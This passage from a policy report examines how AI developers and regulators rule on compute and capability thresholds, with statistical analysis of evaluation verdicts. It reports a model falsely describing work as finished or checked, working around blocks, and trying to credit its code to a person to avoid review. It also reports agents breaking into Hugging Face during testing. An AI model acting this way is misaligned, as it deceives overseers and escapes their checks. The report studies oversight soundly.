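*Distillation* has an even larger effect. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent", and under the guidelines, the compute used to train the parent need not count. Suppose training the parent took 5 × 10^25 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24, and running the parent to produce some of those tokens takes another 1.6 × 10^24. The student's total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold. Including the parent's training, which may account for much of the student's ability, would raise the total to 5.5 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold.

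This exception may not help a developer that distils its own model. Elsewhere the guidelines treat a developer's work on a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If the student is legally the same model as its parent, it is already above the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) similarly concludes that, under the lower threshold for counting as a general-purpose model, smaller variants qualify if the larger originals did. This reading is hard to reconcile with the exception for parents, which applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Better logs would not reduce this uncertainty, because it is about definitions.

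Counting the compute used to train auxiliary models can also push a total over the threshold. Developers often train a separate *reward model* to score the main model's answers, and they need not count the compute used to train it. If a developer used 9.5 × 10^24 operations to train the main model and 1 × 10^24 to train a reward model, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, but it would fall under the threshold if the developer left out the reward model.

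AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows how wide these gaps could become. Erben and colleagues estimate that searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would count the search because it produced training examples suited to the program's current ability, and the Commission's general principle also supports counting it. Developers of language models have begun to use similar methods, so counting rules that make little difference for one generation of models could determine whether the next crosses the threshold.

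Given these gaps, a developer whose compute total is near the threshold should report it with and without each disputed item. The Commission could then see whether the result depends on a measurement or on an interpretation, which a single figure with a 30% margin would not show.

### The developer's records and outside estimates

After training, a developer can replace most of its forecasts with records. It knows the number of parameters exactly and can look up in its logs how many tokens it processed and how long the chips ran. Hardware failures complicate the logs but have little effect on total compute. While Meta trained Llama 3, chips failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. Keeping a log for each chip becomes unwieldy in very large clusters, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages.

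An outsider usually has to guess at least one important input that the developer can look up. Suppose a journalist knows that the developer in the first example ran 8,000 H100s for 40 days, but knows only that utilisation is typically 20% to 60% when training language models. The total could then be anywhere from 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.64 × 10^25 FLOP. The run exceeded the threshold if utilisation was above about 36.6%, which has a probability of 59% if every value in the typical range is equally likely.

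An outsider may not know how many chips a training run used or how long it lasted. Cloud companies have some of this information in their billing records, but a customer can split a run between several companies, and the number of chips it rented gives only an upper limit on the compute it used for training. Regulators could also estimate the compute normally needed to reach a model's benchmark scores, but a developer with unusually efficient methods would then look as if it had under-reported.

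These methods can catch a developer that hides a very large run, but not one that modestly understates its compute. Erben and colleagues suggest treating the two reported estimates as evidence of non-compliance if they differ by more than a factor of ten. Reporting a run of 2 × 10^25 as 9 × 10^24 understates it by a factor of only 2.2. Enforcement near the threshold therefore depends on the developer's own records, which the Commission can request, and on employees willing to report false ones.

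### How well compute stands in for capability

The effort of estimating training compute is harder to justify because models just over the legal threshold are not clearly more capable than those just under it. Erben and colleagues find a strong correlation between the compute used for *pre-training*, the long first stage of training, and how well a model predicts the next token. Compute correlates less strongly with performance averaged over many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Thresholds for helping with cyberattacks or laboratory work concern specific abilities, which compute predicts least well.

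Small amounts of further training can also improve a model's performance substantially. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, about 2% more compute raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. The extra 2% of compute is too small to detect within a 30% margin. The larger token budgets discussed earlier don't count as training compute.

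The threshold also becomes less meaningful over time. The compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2018 to 2024, so the 30% margin equals about two months of growth. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 because they expect the current one to catch too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They see a compute threshold mainly as a way to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer examination.

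For that purpose, the difference between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 hardly matters, and a false pass due to measurement error alone would probably do little harm. The distilled student is a bigger concern because it could be nearly as capable as a model far above the threshold, even though its own compute total is only half the threshold. The AI Act partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact, however little compute its developer counted.

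## How developers ruled when the evidence was unclear

A developer close to a compute threshold can check its logs, but one close to a capability threshold has test results that conflict. Its policy rarely specifies how much doubt is acceptable, so we have to infer its decision rule from what it did next.

### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 was over this threshold. The model had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks,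 and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. This margin is the guard band of unstated size mentioned earlier.

The evidence on Opus 4 conflicted. According to *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises Anthropic's figures, the model beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and the level of concern was 27. A model with a true rate of 80% would score 17 or lower only about 0.02% of the time, so Opus 4 would have passed under almost any rule based on this test alone. But it scored 0.83 on a long virology task, compared with 0.55 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic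 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* also reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. More questions of the same kind would not have resolved this conflict.

Anthropic's use of stronger safeguards on Opus 4 is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, because the company made the decision before it had the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it chose to apply those safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that it could practise using them before it had to. That was sensible preparation, but it meant the results mattered mainly for deciding whether Opus 4 needed the still stricter ASL-4 standard, and Anthropic determined that it didn't.

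"Cannot rule out" is also incomplete as a decision rule, because it doesn't specify how unlikely a result must be before it counts as ruled out. In the invented test, a model at the 20% threshold would solve 5 or fewer of 100 tasks about once in 50,000 tests, so taken literally, even a score of 5 does not rule out that the model is over the threshold. The rule is usable only with a probability cutoff. A score of 14 would rule out that the model is over the threshold if the cutoff were 10%, but not if it were 5%.

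Anthropic described the safeguards as provisional and kept the option of removing them if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Thirteen months later, it still had difficulty saying with full confidence whether a much newer model had crossed the closest successor to the CBRN-3 threshold.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings and the Astra decision

OpenAI took the same approach when it rated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, High in biology in July 2025, and when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High in cyber in February 2026. Both ratings were precautionary, so OpenAI applied the safeguards without finding that either model had reached High. It later described GPT-5.3-Codex carefully, as the first model it had "treated as" High in cyber. As with Opus 4, the uncertainty led to stricter safeguards but did not prevent release.

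Astra was a harder case because the threshold was Critical, which requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's network and tool access, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent. OpenAI took these steps before reaching a final verdict, so this too worked like guarded acceptance.

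On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While attempting these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

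Previously unknown flaws are unusually good evidence, because a model cannot have memorised them. But the threshold refers to exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples come from a browser and an operating system. OpenAI extrapolated from those examples to the wider class, which resembles simple acceptance, in which the decision follows the best estimate. Under guarded rejection, OpenAI would have kept testing until it had demonstrated the capability on many systems, and a dangerous model might have gone without the stricter controls in the meantime.

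The designation did not stop the release, because OpenAI also judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. As part of the evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as classifiers, back up the model's refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. The judgement about safeguards was therefore uncertain too and, like the judgement about capability, had no published limit.

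Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

### Two burdens of proof for Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic judged one model against two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It released the model to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to everyone else, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions sets out the evidence. Because the company, model and date are the same, the two verdicts are better to compare than verdicts from separate releases.

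Mythos 5's scores on the CB-1 tests were mixed. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.56 on questions about virology images, against an expert average of 0.221. On a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, it scored well below even the lower level of concern. Anthropic wrote that its other evidence would lead it to classify the model as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary", and the test results did not show that the model was below the threshold.

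Since its revision in May, the CB-2 threshold has depended on whether a model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose expertise now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not, but said this conclusion was "much less clear" than its earlier CB-2 decisions and that the model was close to the threshold.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from a harmless exercise in protecting rice from an engineered disease. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

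If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time. That result would be less likely if specialists still had a large advantage, so it is evidence against one, but six teams are too few to show that the advantage has gone. All the teams used the model, so nobody knows how the two groups would have compared without it.

However, experts found the model weak at producing new ideas and poor at strategic judgement. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan biological attacks on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also said it could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, and listed this among the limitations that weighed against a CB-2 finding. The missing test therefore counted in the model's favour, which is closer to guarded rejection than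 to guarded acceptance, under which it would have counted against the model.

The verdict also depended on the wording of the threshold. According to the system card, Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so a pass would have been hard to defend under April's "significantly help" wording. Anthropic had good reason to revise that wording, but did so only weeks before the verdict.

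Although Fable 5 passed, Anthropic gave it new classifiers that block advanced biology requests and send them to an older model. It planned to offer the full capabilities to vetted researchers, and it kept its existing ASL-3 security. It acknowledged that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unsafeguarded capabilities, for example by stealing the model's parameters. The new classifiers limit what customers can do but don't protect against theft.

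Such doubts can carry over to later verdicts. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 either. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves a lot of testing but leaves the uncertainty in the original verdict. If there were a 20% chance that the older model was over a threshold, the comparison alone could not show that the new model's chance was lower. A model that is weaker overall may still be stronger in biology.

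### Has AI started to automate AI research?

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic assesses the acceleration by looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Anthropic has used staff opinion as evidence, including a survey of internal use in its evaluations of both Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Employees try a model on longer and messier work than most benchmarks contain, so they may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But a survey only measures what employees believe about the model. If 20 employees answered and none thought it could replace a junior researcher, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar employees who think it could would be about 14%. All 20 could also be wrong for the same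 reason.

A majority rule would make this worse. If 5 of 20 respondents thought the model could do the job, it would pass by 15 votes to 5, even though those five might be better at getting results from it. For a capability threshold, the most successful users are more informative than typical users. The respondents also work for the company that benefits from a pass, and some would be judging whether a machine could replace them.

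Anthropic published evidence for Mythos 5 that is easier to examine. The company used Claude to look for mistakes in 886 cases of staff using a nearly final version of the model for everyday tasks. In 41 of them, the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In 9, it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those 9, it tried to attribute its own code to a person, which would have let it avoid a second review.

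These examples support the verdict on replacement fairly well. The threshold requires a model to replace senior staff too, and someone still has to check the work of a model that reports tests it never ran. The examples would be more persuasive if Anthropic had also published how often its employees make such mistakes.

The evidence on pace is weaker. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a capability index, on which Mythos 5 scored 161.29 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at most 158.91. Both were above the earlier trend by a similar amount, so Anthropic saw no sign of compounding acceleration. From the published 95% intervals, the standard uncertainties are about 2.1 and 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, the difference is

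2.4 ± 2 × √(2.1² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.4 ± 5.4 points

Both no gain and a gain twice as large, 4.8 points, are well within that range. (The two scores share many benchmarks, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the true range narrower.) One pair of models can't show whether the pace has doubled. Anthropic also relied on internal measures of acceleration, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons.

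Anthropic's older tests were a stricter safeguard. They were "rule-out" tasks, meaning that a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the capability. Mythos 5 exceeded the highest human-based threshold on all but one, and Anthropic stopped relying on them for its verdict. Success at these tasks does not prove that a model can replace a research team, but under guarded acceptance, a developer that can no longer rule out a capability has to treat the model as over the threshold until it finds another way to do so. Anthropic instead relied on judgement and passed the model.

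METR tested an early version of the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on further information from Anthropic, METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, but it wanted more time and harder tasks before giving a more confident assessment. Anthropic fairly described this as consistent with its own conclusion, but that does not mean METR's findings were enough to justify a pass.

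Anthropic also found an error in one of the old tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the times. Rerunning the test on fixed hardware raised Opus 4's speedup from 2.99 times to 3.95 times, just below the lowest human-equivalent mark of 4 times. The correction did not change any verdict. More trials on the old hardware would not have revealed the error.

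### Whether the rule changes with the cost

The table compares how unresolved doubt counted in each case.

| Verdict | Stated confidence | How doubt counted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, CBRN-3 | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Against the model (guarded acceptance) | ASL-3 safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, and GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Precautionary High | Against the model (guarded acceptance) | Safeguards before release |
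| Astra, August | Could not rule out Critical | Against the model (guarded acceptance) | Some work paused, tighter security |
| Astra, September | "We now believe" it is Critical | Best estimate (simple acceptance) | Delay and restricted access |
| Mythos 5, CB-1 | Hard to say with full confidence | Against the model (guarded acceptance) | Blocking classifiers |
| Mythos 5, CB-2 | "Much less clear" than before | For the model (closer to guarded rejection) | Formal pass, extra classifiers anyway |
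| Mythos 5, AI research | Not close to replacing staff | For the model (closer to guarded rejection) | Pass |

When the evidence was unclear, developers ruled against the model at the lower thresholds, where a fail means adding classifiers and releasing the product, but in its favour at CB-2 and the AI research threshold, where a fail would be harder to accept. This fits the suspicion that developers are cautious when caution causes them little trouble. Astra is the main exception, since OpenAI accepted delays based on preliminary evidence. But OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Although Astra was not involved, the incident had made the harm from a false pass much easier to imagine.

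Seven verdicts from two companies can't establish a pattern. The developers may also have ruled differently because the models really were further below CB-2 and the research threshold, which describe much greater abilities. In any case, a more expensive false fail would not by itself justify switching the burden of proof. Under the expected-loss rule, it allows a higher probability of being over the threshold only if the harm from a false pass grows by a smaller factor. That condition may not hold, because helping experts to create a new weapon could do far more harm than helping novices to copy an old one.

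### Who should set the margin

Developers have a good argument for using judgement, because test scores can mislead. On the first virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 mark, while the generally weaker Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. A fixed rule based on that task would have cleared the stronger model and flagged the weaker one. Judgement also let Anthropic restrict Fable 5's biology capabilities when the company's formal threshold did not require it.

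A company can decide how much doubt to tolerate about its own product. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders oversees the process and recommends safeguards. Outside testers contribute evidence but don't decide how much doubt is acceptable.

Published policies do little to limit this discretion. In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. None specified a measurable standard for deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks, and none defined the risk it would accept as a combination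 of probability and severity. A company cannot derive a guard band without an accepted level of risk.

Google DeepMind's commitments are uneven. Its framework received the highest score, 50%, for explaining how its security levels follow from its capability thresholds. But for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, the company describes its critical levels as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. A model could reach one of those levels without outsiders knowing what verdict should follow.

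These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company can behave better than its policy requires. The assessment found that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks. For risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, the combined score was 39%. That area is harder, and no company has a complete solution that others could copy.

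Legal incentives may also discourage precision. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. As with the EU's "appropriate" margin, it is harder to prove that a developer broke a vague promise than that it exceeded a 5% false-pass limit. Unless the law also requires a minimum level of detail, developers that make more specific promises face a greater risk of being fined.

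The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argued that the process behind it was breaking down and could not be relied on for the next major model. A company can reach several correct verdicts by judgement even as its tests become less able to reveal a wrong one.

Under the rule suggested earlier for expert panels, judgement can turn a pass into a fail, but only a new test can turn a fail into a pass. This rule would not have changed the Opus 4, CB-1 or Astra verdicts. It would have required Anthropic to treat Mythos 5 as over the AI research threshold from the time the rule-out tasks stopped working until someone built harder ones. Given METR's view and the mistakes in the 886 uses, that would probably have been an expensive false fail. A developer that wanted to avoid this would have had a strong reason to start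 building harder tasks before the old ones stopped working.

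## Reporting the verdict and its confidence

Anthropic called one of its verdicts on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones, and OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A board or regulator acting on such a verdict also needs the threshold as the testers measured it, the result with its uncertainty, the decision rule and the date they fixed it, the probability that the verdict is wrong, the main possible sources of systematic error, and what would change the verdict.

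### What laboratories and developers have to report

Testing laboratories call a reported verdict a *statement of conformity*. Clause 7.8.6 of ISO/IEC 17025, which ILAC quotes, requires the laboratory to document its decision rule, taking into account the risk of false passes and false fails. The laboratory's report must identify which results the statement covers, which specifications the item meets or fails, and which decision rule was applied. The report does not have to include the probability of error.

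UKAS suggests fuller wording. In one example, a metal container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kilopascals, and its measured bursting strength is 495.2 kilopascals. The container fails, and the sample report gives both its conformance probability, 73%, and the 95% required to pass. In another example, an examiner judges the fading of a textile by eye, and the sample report gives the examiner's error rate in a proficiency test. An expert panel that rules on AI models could likewise publish its error rate on models whose capabilities are already known.

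Under Measure 7.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, developers that sign the code must also justify to the AI Office in detail why they accept the risk, including their safety margins. They must describe how they decided to proceed and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report.

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to provide all the relevant results, explain how it ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool spoiled 10% of the attempts, five random samples would include none of the spoiled ones 59% of the time. It would take 29 samples to bring that chance below 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should do so whenever a verdict is close.

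A third set of requirements is voluntary. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Among other things, a developer should state which scores would rule a capability in or out, how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months.

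| What the reader needs | ISO/IEC 17025, clause 7.8.6 | Code, Measures 7.2 and 7.3 | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold as measured | Specification met or not met | Tests, tasks and scoring | Threat model; scores that rule a capability in or out |
| Result and uncertainty | In other clauses | All relevant results; no set format for uncertainty | Score, confidence interval, number of runs |
| Decision rule and its date | The rule; another clause requires agreement on it beforehand | How the developer decided; no date | Whether the score ranges came before or after the test |
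| Probability of error | On file, not necessarily in the report | Safety margin, but no probability | Not required |
| Systematic doubts | Not required | Elicitation; testers' access and resources | Elicitation, active safeguards, disagreements |
| What would change the verdict | Not required | Conditions that would undermine the justification | Results that would have reversed the conclusion |

None of the three requires the report to include the probability of a false pass. STREAM assesses only how well a developer reports its tests, so a system card could meet every criterion and still describe a badly designed evaluation, though outsiders would then have enough information to notice the flaws.

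### What system cards leave out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison measures developers' reporting habits, not their compliance. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what results would have reversed the conclusion.

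Some of the omissions could have changed a reader's judgement. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. When the test's creators later ran their recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The Opus 4 report gave the model's score on a biological weapons test, on which it got 17 of 33 questions right, but included no example question, so outsiders could not tell whether the test required planning or just recall.

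These findings date from 2025, and developers have since published more of their doubts, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. There is still little common guidance on how to word a verdict. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It covers automated tests from choosing a benchmark to debugging the code, but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes an "interpretive layer" for evaluation reports.

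### Probability and confidence

Suppose one model solves 14 of 100 tasks and another solves none of 11. With a flat prior, each has about a 7% probability of being above the 20% threshold. If each then attempts ten more tasks and solves three, the first model's probability rises to 13% and the second's rises to 33%. The second rises more because its original 7% was based on much less evidence.

*Confidence*, in this sense, describes how good the evidence behind a probability is and how easily new evidence could change it. It depends only partly on the number of tasks, because even a very large test deserves little confidence if the model lacked the proper tools. It also depends on the evaluator's access. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), broad analysis and deep access to a company allowed METR to state a limit on risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

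US intelligence agencies and climate scientists both separate confidence from likelihood. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US agencies' standard for written analysis, prohibits analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its 2010 guidance to authors, bases confidence on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Each body has a seven-term scale for likelihood.

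| Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

An event with a 60% probability is "likely" on the Directive 203 scale but not on the IPCC's. Both scales are also too coarse for many capability thresholds. The IPCC's "very unlikely" includes probabilities above and below the earlier 4.8% cut-off, and the 0.17% cut-off for publishing a model's parameters is below the lowest probability on the Directive 203 scale.

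### How readers understand the words

Even a carefully defined scale works only if readers know the definitions. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on that estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports how members of the public in 24 countries interpreted the probability terms in eight sentences from an IPCC report. They took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers who interpreted a capability verdict the same way would overestimate a small chance that a model is dangerous and underestimate a large one. In the study, putting the numerical range next to each term brought interpretations closer to the official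 meaning.

Readers interpret probability terms more accurately when the numerical range appears next to the term. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the Directive 203 terms on 924 people online. Participants' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average without any guide, and 66% with the range in brackets after the term. A table that readers had to click on, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no substantial difference. A glossary at the back of a system card would probably work no better than these.

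Developers may worry that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure alone, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal warning that the figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words. The participants were members of the public reading about topics such as official statistics, and a regulator reading a company's assessment of its own product may react differently. But there is no obvious reason why a vague warning would reassure a regulator more than a range.

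### Three phrases that fit the same score

The invented model's score of 14 out of 100 would support three quite different announcements:

- "We cannot rule out that the model is over the threshold." This is true at a 5% cut-off, because only a score of 13 or lower would rule it out.
- "We found no evidence that the model is over the threshold." This is true if evidence means meeting the standard for guarded rejection, which takes 28 successes.
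- "The model does not meet the threshold." This is true under simple acceptance, because 14 is less than 20.

Every score from 14 to 19 fits all three phrases. The phrases differ because they follow different decision rules, which none of them includes. Without those rules, a reader would probably take the first phrase as a fail and the third as a clear pass.

"No evidence of" also leaves out how thoroughly the testers looked. If they had run only three tasks, a model exactly at the threshold would have had a 51% chance of solving none. "Does not meet" is also ambiguous, because it means a fail for a laboratory sample tested against a specification but a pass for an AI model tested against a capability threshold.

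Leaving out the verdict does not solve the problem, because a report can still imply one. UKAS lets a laboratory print a specification next to a result and leave the decision to the customer, provided that nothing in the report implies conformity. But a chart with a bar at 14% and a threshold line at 20% implies a pass.

A single label can also hide a mixed result. OpenAI rated GPT-4o, released in 2024, Medium for persuasion. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that the model's text only "marginally" crossed into Medium, while its voice was Low. OpenAI published both details, and the overall label was the more cautious of the two ratings. A single label would be more worrying if it reported an overall pass and hid a result that was barely below a threshold.

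### A verdict on the invented model

For a board or regulator, the verdict on the model that solved 14 of 100 tasks could read as follows. The whole example is invented, including the dates.

> The verdict is undetermined, so the safeguards stay. The threshold is a 20% success rate on the defined tasks, with full tools and one attempt each. The model solved 14 of 100 (exact 95% interval 8% to 22%). Under the rule fixed on 1 March, before testing, 13 or fewer solved tasks meant a pass and 28 or more meant the model had crossed the threshold, each with at most a 5% chance of error from luck. The probability that the model is over the threshold is about 7%, or 2% to 42% under the other agreed starting assumptions. Confidence in these figures is low because nobody has measured how much poor elicitation lowers the score. A second team's test on 100 new tasks, due by 1 April, could change the verdict.

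The verdict and its consequence come first because some readers will stop there. The verdict names the exact binomial calculation because that method gives an interval slightly different from the 7% to 21% at the start of this report. The range from 2% to 42% comes from the four priors compared earlier. A regulator should also receive the dated rule and the result of each task so it can repeat the calculation.

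### What developers can keep confidential

Very little in that verdict would help an attacker or a competitor. The dangerous details are in the tasks, which may describe steps in making a weapon, and in the methods testers used to get past a model's safeguards. Publishing the tasks can also spoil a test, since later models may train on them. These are good reasons to withhold test material, but not the number of tasks, the score or the decision rule.

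McCaslin and colleagues suggest redacting the sensitive parts of an example question while leaving enough to show how complex it is. A developer can also give the withheld details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement about them for the system card. Under STREAM, a developer that does this loses no marks for the omission. However, the value of this arrangement depends on what the statement says. Readers would learn much less from "We have reviewed the evaluation" than from "we repeated the calculation and agree with the acceptance limit".

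Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with because the secret material may be the main evidence for the verdict. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on private measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's promise to publish evaluation results while protecting commercially sensitive information. It gave the company 75% for its commitments to share results, but recommended setting criteria for redaction in advance. Otherwise a company could look at the results first and redact the inconvenient ones.

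Confidential reporting to a regulator addresses most concerns about security and commercial secrecy. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, the AI Office receives the developer's report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the report. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline. The interim version must include the justification and the safety margin but need not include the test results, so the office may wait up to three weeks for the evidence behind the developer's argument.

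Confidentiality does not remove the legal incentive to be vague, because the regulator that receives the report may also be the one that imposes a fine. If a developer writes "7%" and releases the model anyway, a court could later quote that figure, which it could not do if the developer had written "very unlikely". The Code already provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and legislators could apply the same principle to an honestly calculated probability of error. They could also require the figure from every developer, so that no company would take on extra legal risk by being the only one to publish it.
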